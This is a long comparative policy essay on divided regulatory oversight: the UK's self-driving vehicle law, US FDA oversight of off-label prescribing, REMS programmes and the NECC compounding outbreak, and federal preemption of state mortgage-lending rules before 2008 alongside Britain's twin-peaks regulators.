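The Law Commissions had consulted on whether a self-driving car should be safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as one who never causes an accident. Some people thought all three standards were too low. The Law Commissions decided that the choice was political and recommended leaving it to the minister, but Parliament wrote the careful and competent standard into the Act.

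That phrase is familiar from the law on careless driving, where a court considers what one person did on one occasion. It is harder to apply to thousands of cars. Statisticians can estimate how often the average driver crashes, but crash records don't separate careful drivers from the rest. The average also includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so it is a fairly low standard. In June 2026 the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) promised a standard higher than the average driver's but did not settle how much higher.

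An overall improvement can also leave some people worse off. The Law Commissions gave the example of early American airbags, which had to inflate with great force to protect an adult man who wasn't wearing a seat belt. That force endangered children and smaller women. Airbags saved many lives, but NHTSA attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to them. Driving software could reduce total deaths but be worse at recognising people in wheelchairs. The Law Commissions therefore wanted companies to assess how their cars would affect different groups before seeking authorisation.

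The government's draft statement contains ten principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. They cover matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. The transport technology association ITS UK supports them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). An article by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, with the same title as CMS's (2026), notes that the government saw no need for a separate principle on explainability. That is defensible if results matter most, but investigators will still need to know why a car ran a red light. The government has also published research into what the public understands by "careful and competent" driving, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). This research may help ministers justify a threshold, but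 it can't supply the missing crash statistics.

### Investigating mistakes and punishing concealment

Once the first authorisation takes effect, the government must report every year on how self-driving cars are performing. It can also make rules requiring police forces and local councils to report incidents, which would turn the kind of help that police in Maryland gave NHTSA into a legal duty.

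The Act also creates inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as Britain already does for air, rail and marine accidents. They can demand information from companies and interview witnesses before the police do. People may speak more freely to someone who isn't trying to punish them. But the inspectors will be civil servants appointed by the Secretary of State. An inspector who concludes that a car should never have been authorised will have to report that to the minister who authorised it.

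This approach depends on companies being honest, so the Act punishes concealment more severely than driving errors. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information the law requires. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence. A company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions. If a company left facts out of its account of a crash, as Cruise did in California, it might be fined and its executives might face prison.

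Marketing can create a different kind of false confidence. The Act lets ministers reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised cars, and bans marketing likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. The maximum sentence is two years, and a company can commit the offence from abroad. In November 2026 Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, links the change to the company's efforts to win approval in the EU and the UK.

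### London's robotaxis still have drivers

Much of the Act has yet to take effect in practice. The government can't authorise any cars until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on the draft closed on September 9, 2026, and ministers expect the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Until then, nobody can claim the immunity of a user-in-charge.

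One part of the Act started earlier. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run trial passenger services, with or without a driver, outside the usual taxi rules. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, chose not to use this scheme when they began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on September 3. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that they used ordinary private-hire licences. Under these older rules, there must be a driver at the wheel, who remains legally responsible even while the software drives. No company had then completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

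The permit scheme also requires the government to get the local licensing authority's consent for services that resemble taxis. In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL). An authority that doesn't answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, counts as having consented.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should grant the permits itself. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London. It had also heard about cars that hesitated or dealt poorly with emergency services, and about unconvincing plans for passengers who fall ill or are assaulted. The cars on trial could not carry wheelchairs, and the companies planned to run them without a driver to help older or disabled people get in.

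Many of these objections concern work that human drivers do besides driving. The Act requires permit holders to publish reports on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people, but a company can report on its efforts without providing much help. The government can attach stricter conditions to a permit, and TfL can refuse consent if it finds the conditions inadequate. In October TfL had still not said when it would publish guidance on how it would decide.

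## Medicines: one regulator approves the drug, others oversee the doctor and the pharmacist

An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company submits evidence from trials that the drug is safe and works for a particular use. If the FDA agrees, it approves both the drug for that use and the wording of the label. American carmakers don't need this kind of approval before they sell a car.

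After the FDA approves a drug, state medical boards oversee the doctors who prescribe it, and state pharmacy boards oversee the pharmacists who dispense it. The boards license these professionals and can discipline them. Congress has never let the FDA regulate the practice of medicine, so the agency can tell a company what to print on a drug's label but generally can't make a doctor follow it.

### Prescribing off the label

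Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others without asking the agency. They may also change the dose or give it to kinds of patients the label doesn't mention. This "off-label" prescribing is legal, though a careless doctor may still be sued or disciplined by the state medical board. Companies may not promote such uses (Dartmouth, 2006), so a sales representative who suggests an epilepsy drug for back pain may be breaking federal law, even though a doctor may prescribe it for that purpose.

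Doctors have good reasons to want this freedom. Methotrexate, the drug in the hospital example, began as a cancer treatment, and doctors were giving it to arthritis patients years before the FDA approved that use in 1988. Adding a use to a label requires trials, and a company has little reason to pay for them once its patent has expired and competitors can sell the same drug. A label can therefore lag behind medical knowledge for commercial reasons.

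Some patients would have few treatments without off-label prescribing. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50 to 75 percent of cancer therapies are off-label, and that 62 percent of children's visits in a large outpatient study led to an off-label prescription. Doctors also discover new uses this way. But *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* cautions that one doctor may not treat enough patients to distinguish a drug's effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery.

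Doctors' freedom to prescribe off-label is harder to defend because they often use it without good evidence. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 national survey that linked prescriptions to diagnoses. For 160 common drugs, it classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as FDA-approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or none. About 21 percent of all use was off-label, and 73 percent of that had little or no scientific support (95 percent confidence interval, 61 to 84 percent). Together, these figures suggest that roughly 15 percent of all use of these drugs was both unapproved and poorly supported. Among psychiatric drugs, only 4 percent of off-label use had strong scientific support.

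A poorly supported treatment may still work, since often nobody has run the trial. The figures are also 25 years old, but the practice doesn't seem to have declined. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use in the United States* put the off-label share at 25 percent, using data from 2016 to 2021 and a broad definition of approved use.

Gabapentin, an epilepsy medicine, had the highest off-label share in the 2001 data, at 83 percent. Doctors' independent judgment is unlikely to explain all of that use. In 2004 the drug's maker, Warner-Lambert, pleaded guilty to promoting it for unapproved uses, and the settlement cost more than $430 million. The FDA influences off-label use mainly through its rule against such promotion, and in this case the punishment came years after the sales campaign.

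Many doctors also don't know when they are prescribing a drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved. American Medical News (2009) reported on a national survey in which doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use about half the time, roughly what they would have scored by guessing. The label is the FDA's standard way of telling doctors what it has learned about a drug. If doctors can't recall which uses it covers, they often depart from it without deliberately choosing to.

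### Harm follows weak evidence

The largest early study of whether off-label prescribing harms adults came from Canada, where doctors have similar freedom. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 46,021 patients of primary care clinics in Quebec. The clinics' electronic records let doctors note why they had prescribed each drug and what happened afterwards. The patients received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009 and had 3,484 adverse drug events by the end of 2010.

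| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 patient-months | Risk compared with approved use, after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

Off-label use came with about seven more adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment than approved use. This small added risk per patient adds up to many injuries across a country. Where strong evidence supported an off-label use, the risk was not significantly different from that of approved use, although the data are also consistent with a moderate increase.

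The study can't prove that off-label prescribing caused the extra harm, because patients who get unapproved treatments may be sicker to begin with, and statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the quality of the evidence for a use mattered more than whether the use was approved. If so, a ban on off-label prescribing would be a clumsy remedy, because it would also stop the well-supported uses.

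American regulators mostly lack the information they would need for a better remedy. A US prescription usually doesn't have to state the diagnosis, so a pharmacist may not know whether it is off-label, and neither the FDA nor a state board receives a routine count of off-label prescriptions. Eguale and colleagues recommend that future health records track the reason for each prescription and its results.

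### Federal conditions on doctors, imposed through the maker

The FDA lacks power over doctors, but it can indirectly influence how they use some dangerous drugs. Under a 2007 law, it can require a drug's maker to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) if the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The simplest kind only gives patients and doctors extra safety information. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA can add "elements to assure safe use", according to the federal appeals court ruling *GenBioPro, Inc. v. Raynes* (4th Cir. 2025). These may require doctors to complete special training, restrict where the drug is dispensed, or require monitoring of patients.

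The FDA's order binds the company, which passes the conditions on to doctors and pharmacies. They must enrol in the company's programme and agree to its terms before they can prescribe or dispense the drug. For example, patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests to get isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects.

Congress limited this power by requiring that the conditions be proportionate to a specific serious risk on the drug's label and not unduly burden patients' access to the drug. The FDA has used the power sparingly. The dissenting judge in *GenBioPro* counted 77 active programmes, compared with more than 10,000 approved drugs in circulation.

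Fast-acting fentanyl was a difficult case for the FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). These lozenges, tablets and sprays deliver a powerful opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden surges of pain in cancer patients whose bodies were already used to opioids, because the same dose can stop other people's breathing. From 2012, outpatients could get the drugs only through a REMS, which required doctors to study the risks, pass a test and enrol.

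Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, examined the programme's first five years using FDA documents obtained through public records requests. The training seemed to have taught most people that patients without opioid tolerance must not take these drugs. In surveys of nearly 790 people a year after the launch, 87 percent of prescribers, 86 percent of pharmacists and 91 percent of patients knew this, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA program may have failed to prevent inappropriate opioid use* (2019). Yet after five years, insurance claims indicated that between 34.6 and 55.4 percent of patients prescribed the drugs lacked this tolerance, as Drug Topics reports in *Between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients prescribed TIRF were opioid-intolerant*.

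Ignorance can't explain much of that. The programme verified that a doctor had enrolled, but it had no reliable way to check whether each patient met the criteria. It had a plan for dealing with doctors who broke the rules, but Rollman and colleagues found no report that it had removed any for inappropriate prescribing. The companies running it also earned money from every prescription. In 2019 a jury convicted the founder of Insys, which made a fentanyl spray, and four other executives of a racketeering conspiracy that involved bribing doctors to prescribe the spray.

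A second study, by William Fleischman and colleagues, found somewhat better results for the programme. They analysed claims from 2010 to 2014 in Medicare's drug insurance, which mainly covers older people. Prescriptions fell in the programme's first year but were close to their earlier level by the end of 2014, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*. But Hackensack Meridian Health's *Fentanyl Scripts After FDA REMS Program* (2019) reports that prescriptions for patients without previous opioid tolerance, the group most at risk, stayed lower. The programme probably prevented some dangerous prescribing, though doctors were also becoming warier of opioids in those years for other reasons.

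In 2020 the FDA began requiring doctors to document the patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription. This addressed the problem more directly than another test of doctors' knowledge would have. State medical boards could have disciplined the doctors involved, but the programme sent its prescribing data to the companies and the FDA, not to the boards.

### May a state restrict a drug that the FDA has approved?

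Federal law on prescription drugs has no preemption clause like the one for cars. The clause Congress wrote in 1976 covers only medical devices, a category that now includes some software. Courts have therefore had to decide when state law still applies to prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a woman who had lost her arm after an injection sue the drug's maker under state law for an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved the label.

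A state ban on an approved drug challenges the FDA more directly than a lawsuit over the drug's label. In 2014 Massachusetts tried to ban Zohydro, a long-acting opioid that the FDA had approved a few months earlier, and a federal judge blocked the ban. Courts have since faced the same question over mifepristone, the first of two drugs used in a medication abortion. The FDA has applied a REMS to mifepristone since 2011. It loosened the conditions in 2016, when it let qualified health professionals other than doctors prescribe the drug, and again in 2023, when it dropped the requirement for an in-person visit.

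West Virginia banned most abortions in 2022, including those induced by drugs. GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, argued that the 2007 law on REMS programmes preempted the ban as applied to its product. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument by two votes to one in July 2025. The majority reasoned that the state had decided whether an abortion may take place, while the FDA decides how doctors and pharmacists must handle the drug if one does. It described the federal rules as "a regulatory floor, not a ceiling", meaning states could add protections but not weaken federal ones. It also worried that a win for GenBioPro would stop states from limiting prescriptions of addictive opioids.

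Judge DeAndrea Gist Benjamin, dissenting, thought the state had intruded on the FDA's authority by making it a crime for federally certified professionals to prescribe a federally regulated drug. Benjamin argued that Congress had told the FDA to balance safety against access, and that the ban upset that balance. The law professor Greer Donley said in Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Drug Ruling Unlikely to End Debate on State Oversight* (2025) that the decision could in theory support bans on other approved drugs.

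North Carolina permits some medication abortions but imposes conditions that the FDA once required and later dropped, such as in-person visits and prescription only by a doctor. In 2024 a federal judge blocked the conditions that the FDA had considered and rejected, and left the others in force. Both sides appealed to the court that upheld West Virginia's ban.

In the *Supplemental Brief for Amy Bryant, M.D.*, Mezzina, Temkin and Masiello (2026), lawyers for the doctor who sued, rely on *Geier*, the airbag case in which the Supreme Court protected a deliberate federal choice from contrary state law. They argue that a state may ban a procedure for its own reasons but may not overrule the FDA's finding that a particular safety condition is unnecessary. Otherwise, they warn, a state could reimpose restrictions the FDA has rejected on vaccines or any other drug. State legislators defending the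 law reply in the *Intervenors Supplemental Brief* (2026) that the *GenBioPro* decision settled the matter, because a state that imposes further conditions is adding to a federal minimum.

The court heard the case on October 28, 2026. Kokai reports in *NC case reminds us that court battles over abortion are far from over* that one judge asked whether it would be strange to let a state ban nearly all abortions but not impose milder restrictions on the drug. The doctor's side can answer that the two rest on different judgments, because a state second-guesses the FDA about safety only when it restricts the drug. But under that reasoning, a state that wants to restrict a drug has a reason to go further than it otherwise would. The court had not ruled by late November.

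For now, FDA approval lets a company sell a drug but doesn't guarantee that patients in every state can get it. States have more freedom over access to approved drugs than over car design.

### A pharmacy that worked like a factory

Pharmacists sometimes compound a medicine, which means mixing it for a particular patient, for example to leave out a dye that causes an allergy or to turn a tablet into a liquid for a child. The FDA doesn't approve these mixtures, because requiring trials for a product made for one patient would be impractical. State pharmacy boards have traditionally overseen compounding.

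The New England Compounding Center (NECC) obtained a Massachusetts pharmacy licence in 1998. State law required it to have a prescription for an individual patient before making each dose, but it made drugs in batches and shipped them to clinics, sometimes with no prescription and sometimes with false patient names. By 2012 NECC had licences to ship to at least 45 states. That year three lots of its steroid injection, totalling more than 17,000 doses, contained a fungus. Doctors injected the drug near patients' spines, and many developed meningitis.

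The Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012) traces the warnings back to 2002, when the FDA heard that at least two patients had gone to hospital with meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid involved in the 2012 outbreak. The FDA tested 16 unused vials and found bacteria in five. State inspectors joined part of the FDA's inspection, so both regulators knew early on that the company had trouble keeping its drugs sterile.

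In February 2003, officials from the FDA and the Massachusetts board met to discuss whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. They concluded that the findings so far pointed to compounding, and the FDA said it would generally defer to the state in such cases. An FDA inspection report that month recommended that the state stop the company from manufacturing until it could make its products dependably, and that the FDA go to court if the state wouldn't act. The state didn't stop production. The FDA didn't go to court and, as far as the committee could tell, didn't check what the state had done.

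The board voted in September 2004 for a public reprimand and probation. NECC's lawyer objected that a public reprimand would set off investigations in other states. In January 2006 the board accepted a much weaker agreement, which it called "non-disciplinary" and did not report to the national association of pharmacy boards. NECC had to hire an outside inspection firm, which soon declared the company largely compliant. Six days after that report, a jury convicted the firm's chief executive and its head of compliance of fraud in an unrelated case.

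The FDA sent NECC a warning letter in December 2006, more than two years after the inspection that prompted it. The agency complained that the company was selling drugs without prescriptions for individual patients and had told doctors' offices they could give a staff member's name instead of a patient's. In 2008 the FDA threatened to seize products or seek a court order and promised to check on the company at a future inspection, but it took no further action until the outbreak.

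Both regulators had a last chance to act on warnings from Colorado. In 2011, Colorado's pharmacy board ordered NECC to stop supplying hospitals without prescriptions. FDA staff received a copy of the order but apparently didn't send it to Massachusetts. In July 2012, while NECC was still making the contaminated lots, Colorado sent Massachusetts a complaint with photographs of drugs that NECC had shipped without prescriptions. Officials found the complaint that November in the email of the Massachusetts board's executive director, whose staff had never acted on it.

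The committee counted 32 deaths and 461 infections by mid-November 2012. The final federal count, a year later, was 64 deaths among 753 cases in 20 states. A jury convicted NECC's head, Barry Cadden, of racketeering and fraud in 2017.

A report quoted by Claims Journal (2012) said that compounders operated in "a regulatory gap" between state-regulated pharmacies and federally regulated manufacturers. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the federal compounding statute's limits on advertising, which left the legal status of the rest of the statute uncertain. House Republicans later found that the FDA had suspended inspections of compounders in 2011 on its lawyers' advice, according to Fox News' *FDA had many complaints on Massachusetts pharmacy, report says*.

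But the FDA still had its general powers over adulterated and unapproved drugs, and the board could have revoked the licence at any time. By the definitions used here, this was mostly a regulatory overlap. Both regulators had enough power and information to act, but each could treat the company as the other's responsibility. Buzbee's idea of a regulatory commons describes their behaviour better than the idea of a gap in the law. The Senate HELP Committee blamed "bureaucratic inertia".

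### The line Congress drew in 2013

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. The act removed the unconstitutional advertising rules, which ended most of the doubt about the older compounding statute. It also created a category of business called the "outsourcing facility". A company that wants to make compounded drugs in bulk for hospitals can register with the FDA as an outsourcing facility. It then pays fees, follows federal manufacturing standards, reports serious adverse events and accepts FDA inspections.

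| Business | Needs a prescription for each patient? | Must follow federal manufacturing standards? | Needs FDA approval for each drug? | Main overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding pharmacy | Yes | No | No | State board |
| Outsourcing facility | No | Yes | No | FDA |
| Conventional manufacturer | No | Yes | Yes | FDA |

This was a sensible fix because it gave hospitals a lawful source for the kind of supply that NECC had provided unlawfully. Officials also no longer had to debate whether a company was "really" a manufacturer. They could check whether it had prescriptions and, if it didn't, whether it had registered.

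Later reviews were mixed. Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that the FDA had taken steps to apply the law, but that some states and industry groups were having difficulty with it. One complaint was that doctors could no longer easily keep a stock of compounded drugs in their offices. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that most hospitals got compounded drugs from outsourcing facilities, which suggests that the new category had met a need. But registration is voluntary, and fewer than a hundred companies had signed up after ten years, while thousands of pharmacies still compound under state oversight.

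Communication between regulators has been harder to fix. The Act tells the FDA to alert state boards when it learns that a pharmacy is breaking the compounding rules. That requirement might have led the FDA to pass Colorado's order on to Massachusetts. Under an older provision, a pharmacy may send no more than 5 percent of its prescriptions out of state unless its state has signed an agreement with the FDA on handling complaints and sharing information. The FDA didn't publish a final version of that agreement until 2020. Compounding pharmacies sued, and in 2021 a judge sent the agreement back to the FDA because the agency had not properly considered its effect on small businesses. The FDA then said it would not enforce the 5 percent limit while it wrote new rules.

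The dividing line also depends on prescriptions and takes little account of scale. Online medicine has made prescriptions easy to collect. When the weight-loss drug semaglutide ran short in 2022, federal law allowed pharmacies to make copies. Online clinics matched large numbers of customers with prescribers, and state-licensed pharmacies filled the orders one named patient at a time. The FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025 and told the pharmacies to stop making copies. By then it had received hundreds of reports of harm, some from people who had injected several times the right dose. It couldn't tell how many cases it had missed, because federal law doesn't require these pharmacies to report them.

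## Mortgage lending: what happened when federal regulators displaced state rules

Courts are still deciding how far a state may restrict an FDA-approved drug, but in mortgage lending a federal regulator tried to settle a similar question itself. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, told those banks that many state lending laws did not apply to them. Other lenders in the same towns still had to obey those laws, so economists could compare the two groups in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

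### A supervisor for each kind of lender

Before the crisis, an American mortgage lender's legal form determined who supervised it. The OCC supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the savings institutions that specialised in home loans. State-chartered banks answered to their state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits, generally needed state licences, but no federal agency routinely examined them. A bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, as Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, did in 2007 when it moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

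Bank supervisors mainly wanted to know whether a bank would stay solvent, and a loan can be safe for the bank but terrible for the borrower. Suppose a bank lends a large sum to a retired widow who has a small pension and a valuable house. If she can't pay, she loses her home, but the bank can sell it and recover its money, so the loan looks safe to anyone checking the bank's accounts.

Several federal bodies had some responsibility for protecting the borrower. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules on disclosing the cost of a loan, the housing department wrote those on closing costs, and the Federal Trade Commission could sue mortgage companies, though not banks, for deception. From 1994 the Federal Reserve could also prohibit unfair mortgage practices by any lender, but it issued broad rules under that power only in July 2008, after the market for subprime loans (expensive loans to people with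 poor credit) had collapsed.

The states acted sooner. North Carolina passed a broad law against predatory lending in 1999, and about thirty states had some kind of predatory lending law by the end of 2007, according to White, Reid and colleagues in *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*. The laws typically covered loans with very high interest or fees. Many restricted prepayment penalties, which are charges for paying off a loan early that can trap borrowers in expensive loans. Some required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the payments.

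### The 2004 exemption

The OCC's rule exempted national banks from any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" their power to lend or take deposits. The OCC's *On Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004) gives laws on loan terms and state licensing as examples. National banks still had to obey ordinary state law on matters such as contracts, crime and zoning. An OCC bulletin (2004) explains that, under a companion rule, state officials could not inspect a national bank or compel it to comply with laws about its banking business, and could not use the courts to do so indirectly.

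The OCC also adopted its own standards against predatory lending. One prohibited lending based mainly on the value of a borrower's home without regard to their ability to repay, which would have covered the widow's loan. But these few general standards replaced detailed state laws, and the OCC, which was responsible for enforcing them, was mainly concerned with solvency and drew its budget from fees paid by banks.

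The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* describes the OCC's case as partly legal, based on earlier court decisions, and partly practical. The practical argument resembles the one for uniform car standards, since a bank that lends nationwide would prefer to offer the same loan everywhere. It is weaker for loans than for cars because lenders already adapt their paperwork to each state's property and foreclosure law, and changing a contract doesn't require a new production line.

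The exemption also covered companies that national banks owned, which led to *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Wachovia Mortgage made home loans in Michigan, where it was registered. In 2003 it became a subsidiary of Wachovia's national bank and gave up its registration. Linda Watters, the state's financial regulator, told the company it could no longer lend there. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Wachovia, holding that federal law protected a national bank's mortgage business from state licensing and inspection whether the bank ran the business itself or through a subsidiary. The dissenters argued that Congress had never given state-chartered companies this immunity. Michigan lost its power to inspect the lender because the lender had moved within its corporate group.

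In 2009, after the subprime boom had ended, the Court gave the states back some of that power. It held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* that states could sue national banks to enforce the state laws that still applied to them, though states still could not inspect the banks.

### What the exempted banks did next

Lending standards fell across the country in the mid-2000s, so a rise in bad loans at national banks after 2004 wouldn't by itself show that the exemption from state rules was responsible. Ding, Quercia and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the exemption from that of the boom in *The Preemption Effect* (2010) and in a journal article, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012). They relied on the fact that the exemption covered only certain lenders and mattered only in states with antipredatory lending laws. If the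 exemption weakened standards, loans from exempted lenders in those states should have worsened by more than the general trend would explain.

That is broadly what they found. Default risk rose on loans from exempted lenders, and for refinancing it often rose more than at independent mortgage companies, which still had to follow state law. But independent companies are an imperfect comparison group because they had different customers and sources of funding, and were also lowering their standards during those years. The result also varied by type of loan, so it is better evidence that the exemption did some harm than of how much harm it did.

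According to *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, by the Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in the states where they had previously faced stricter laws. This was a larger increase than in other states. Part of the increase may reflect the failure of independent subprime lenders in 2007, which would have raised the banks' share even if they had made no additional loans.

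In *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar looked at loan terms, which lenders control more directly than they control defaults. After the exemption, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties than national banks in states without such laws. Comparing national banks with one another avoids some of the problems of comparing them with independent companies. In a 2015 draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, they also reported more loans with "negative amortization", in which the monthly payment doesn't cover the interest and the debt grows.

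They also found that in counties where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors that the OCC didn't regulate began to offer more contracts with risky features too. State laws usually left some room for this, because they applied only to loans above certain cost thresholds. Many states also had "parity" laws that gave their own banks the same freedoms as national banks. Exempting one group of lenders therefore put pressure on the rules for everyone else, and counting only the exempted banks' loans may understate the harm.

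### Lenders that only the states supervised

Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York, went much further and called the federal government "a willing accomplice to the lenders". *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* disputes that preemption led to the crisis and rejects the crisis as a reason to curtail preemption.

This defence has considerable merit. In 2008 the OCC listed the lenders with the most foreclosures on risky loans in the ten hardest-hit metropolitan areas. States alone had supervised 12 of the 21 companies on the list, including New Century, one of the biggest subprime specialists. Even the campaign group's figures imply that in the states where national banks' share had grown most, other lenders made about four in five subprime loans in 2007. The 2004 rule left the states' authority over independent mortgage companies intact, and those companies still made a great many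 bad loans. Some states had weak laws, and some had too few examiners to enforce their laws.

Competition from exempted banks can explain only part of this, because subprime specialists were growing quickly before 2004. The exemption probably made a bad market somewhat worse. That is a much milder criticism than Spitzer's, but it is still a reason not to displace state rules before an adequate federal replacement exists.

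### Two supervisors, one bank

State regulators' weak performance might have had more to do with the lenders they oversaw than with how they worked. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) separates these explanations unusually well by comparing federal and state ratings of the same banks. The law lets federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and both rate each bank's soundness under the same criteria. A fixed schedule decides whose turn it is, so a bank in trouble can't arrange to get the more lenient examiner.

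Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital when federal supervisors were in charge. Agarwal and colleagues linked state leniency to more bank failures and lower repayment of government assistance, so the federal supervisors seem to have had reason to be strict.

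They attributed the difference to how much weight each side gave local economic conditions and, to some extent, to the resources each had. A state official may hesitate to make a bank cut its lending in a town that is already losing jobs. The 2012 draft had also listed industry influence as a cause, but the published version found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors were unhappy with the draft. Their association sent comments on it (CSBS 2012), and some supervisors complained that two of its four authors worked for the Federal Reserve.

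The study is about solvency, so it doesn't show whether federal officials protected borrowers better. The states had acted first to protect borrowers. The study also doesn't show that distance makes supervisors better. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that when a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. Local examiners apparently knew things that a distant office missed. On this evidence, the best arrangement might be federal examiners who work near the banks they examine.

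### A federal bureau for borrowers

Congress addressed both problems in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over consumer-protection powers from seven agencies. The bureau writes rules for lenders of every legal form. It examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and mortgage companies of any size, including the independent ones that federal regulators had not examined before. The Act also required lenders in every state to check that borrowers could repay.

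The Act allowed states to give consumers more protection than federal law does, and it narrowed the OCC's power to displace their laws. A state consumer finance law is now displaced if it discriminates against national banks, if another federal law overrides it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers. The OCC must decide this case by case and support its decision with substantial evidence. Congress also removed the exemption for subsidiaries, which reversed the result in *Watters*. The OCC dropped the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition" in 2011 but kept most of its list of displaced laws.

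### Britain's twin peaks

Britain had the opposite trouble before the crisis. One body, the Financial Services Authority, handled both solvency and the treatment of customers. Its own review of the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that it had given too little attention to solvency. In April 2013 the government replaced it with two regulators, an arrangement known as "twin peaks". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checks how they treat customers and behave in markets. (It also supervises the soundness of thousands of smaller firms, so the division is not perfectly neat.)

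The PRA would ask whether the bank that lent to the widow could survive if many such loans failed, and the FCA would ask whether she could afford the payments and understood them. The two regulators divide oversight of the same bank by objective. Car regulation is closer to a division by stage of the supply chain, because NHTSA deals with the manufacturer and a state deals with the driver. A mortgage also has a supply chain. A broker may find the borrower, a lender provides the money, and an investment bank may bundle the loan with others and sell the bundle to investors. Dividing by stage would give each of those businesses its own regulator.

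| How regulators divide the work | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By the firm's legal form | US mortgage lending before 2010 | A firm can change its form to get another regulator |
| By objective | Britain's PRA and FCA | Two regulators can make conflicting demands of one firm |
| By stage of the supply chain | US rules for carmakers and drivers | A risk can arise between stages, where neither regulator has the full picture |

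A division by objective is harder to escape, because selling a loan through a different company doesn't change whether the borrower can afford it. But it requires the regulators to settle conflicts. British banks eventually paid customers about £38 billion for mis-sold payment insurance. An order on that scale is good for customers but leaves banks with less money to absorb losses.

Parliament gave the PRA and FCA a legal duty to coordinate and required them to publish an agreement on how they do it. They must consult each other on rules, and the head of each sits on the other's governing body. A new bank applies to the PRA, which can't authorise it without the FCA's consent. The PRA can block an FCA decision that might threaten financial stability, or cause a bank to fail in a way that would. The FCA has no equivalent veto. The American law also favours stability, since a council of financial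 regulators can set aside a CFPB rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule endangers the financial system.

This priority is sensible in an emergency, when a bank's collapse would hurt its customers too. But officials may give way long before an emergency, and a veto can lead them to do so even if nobody uses it.

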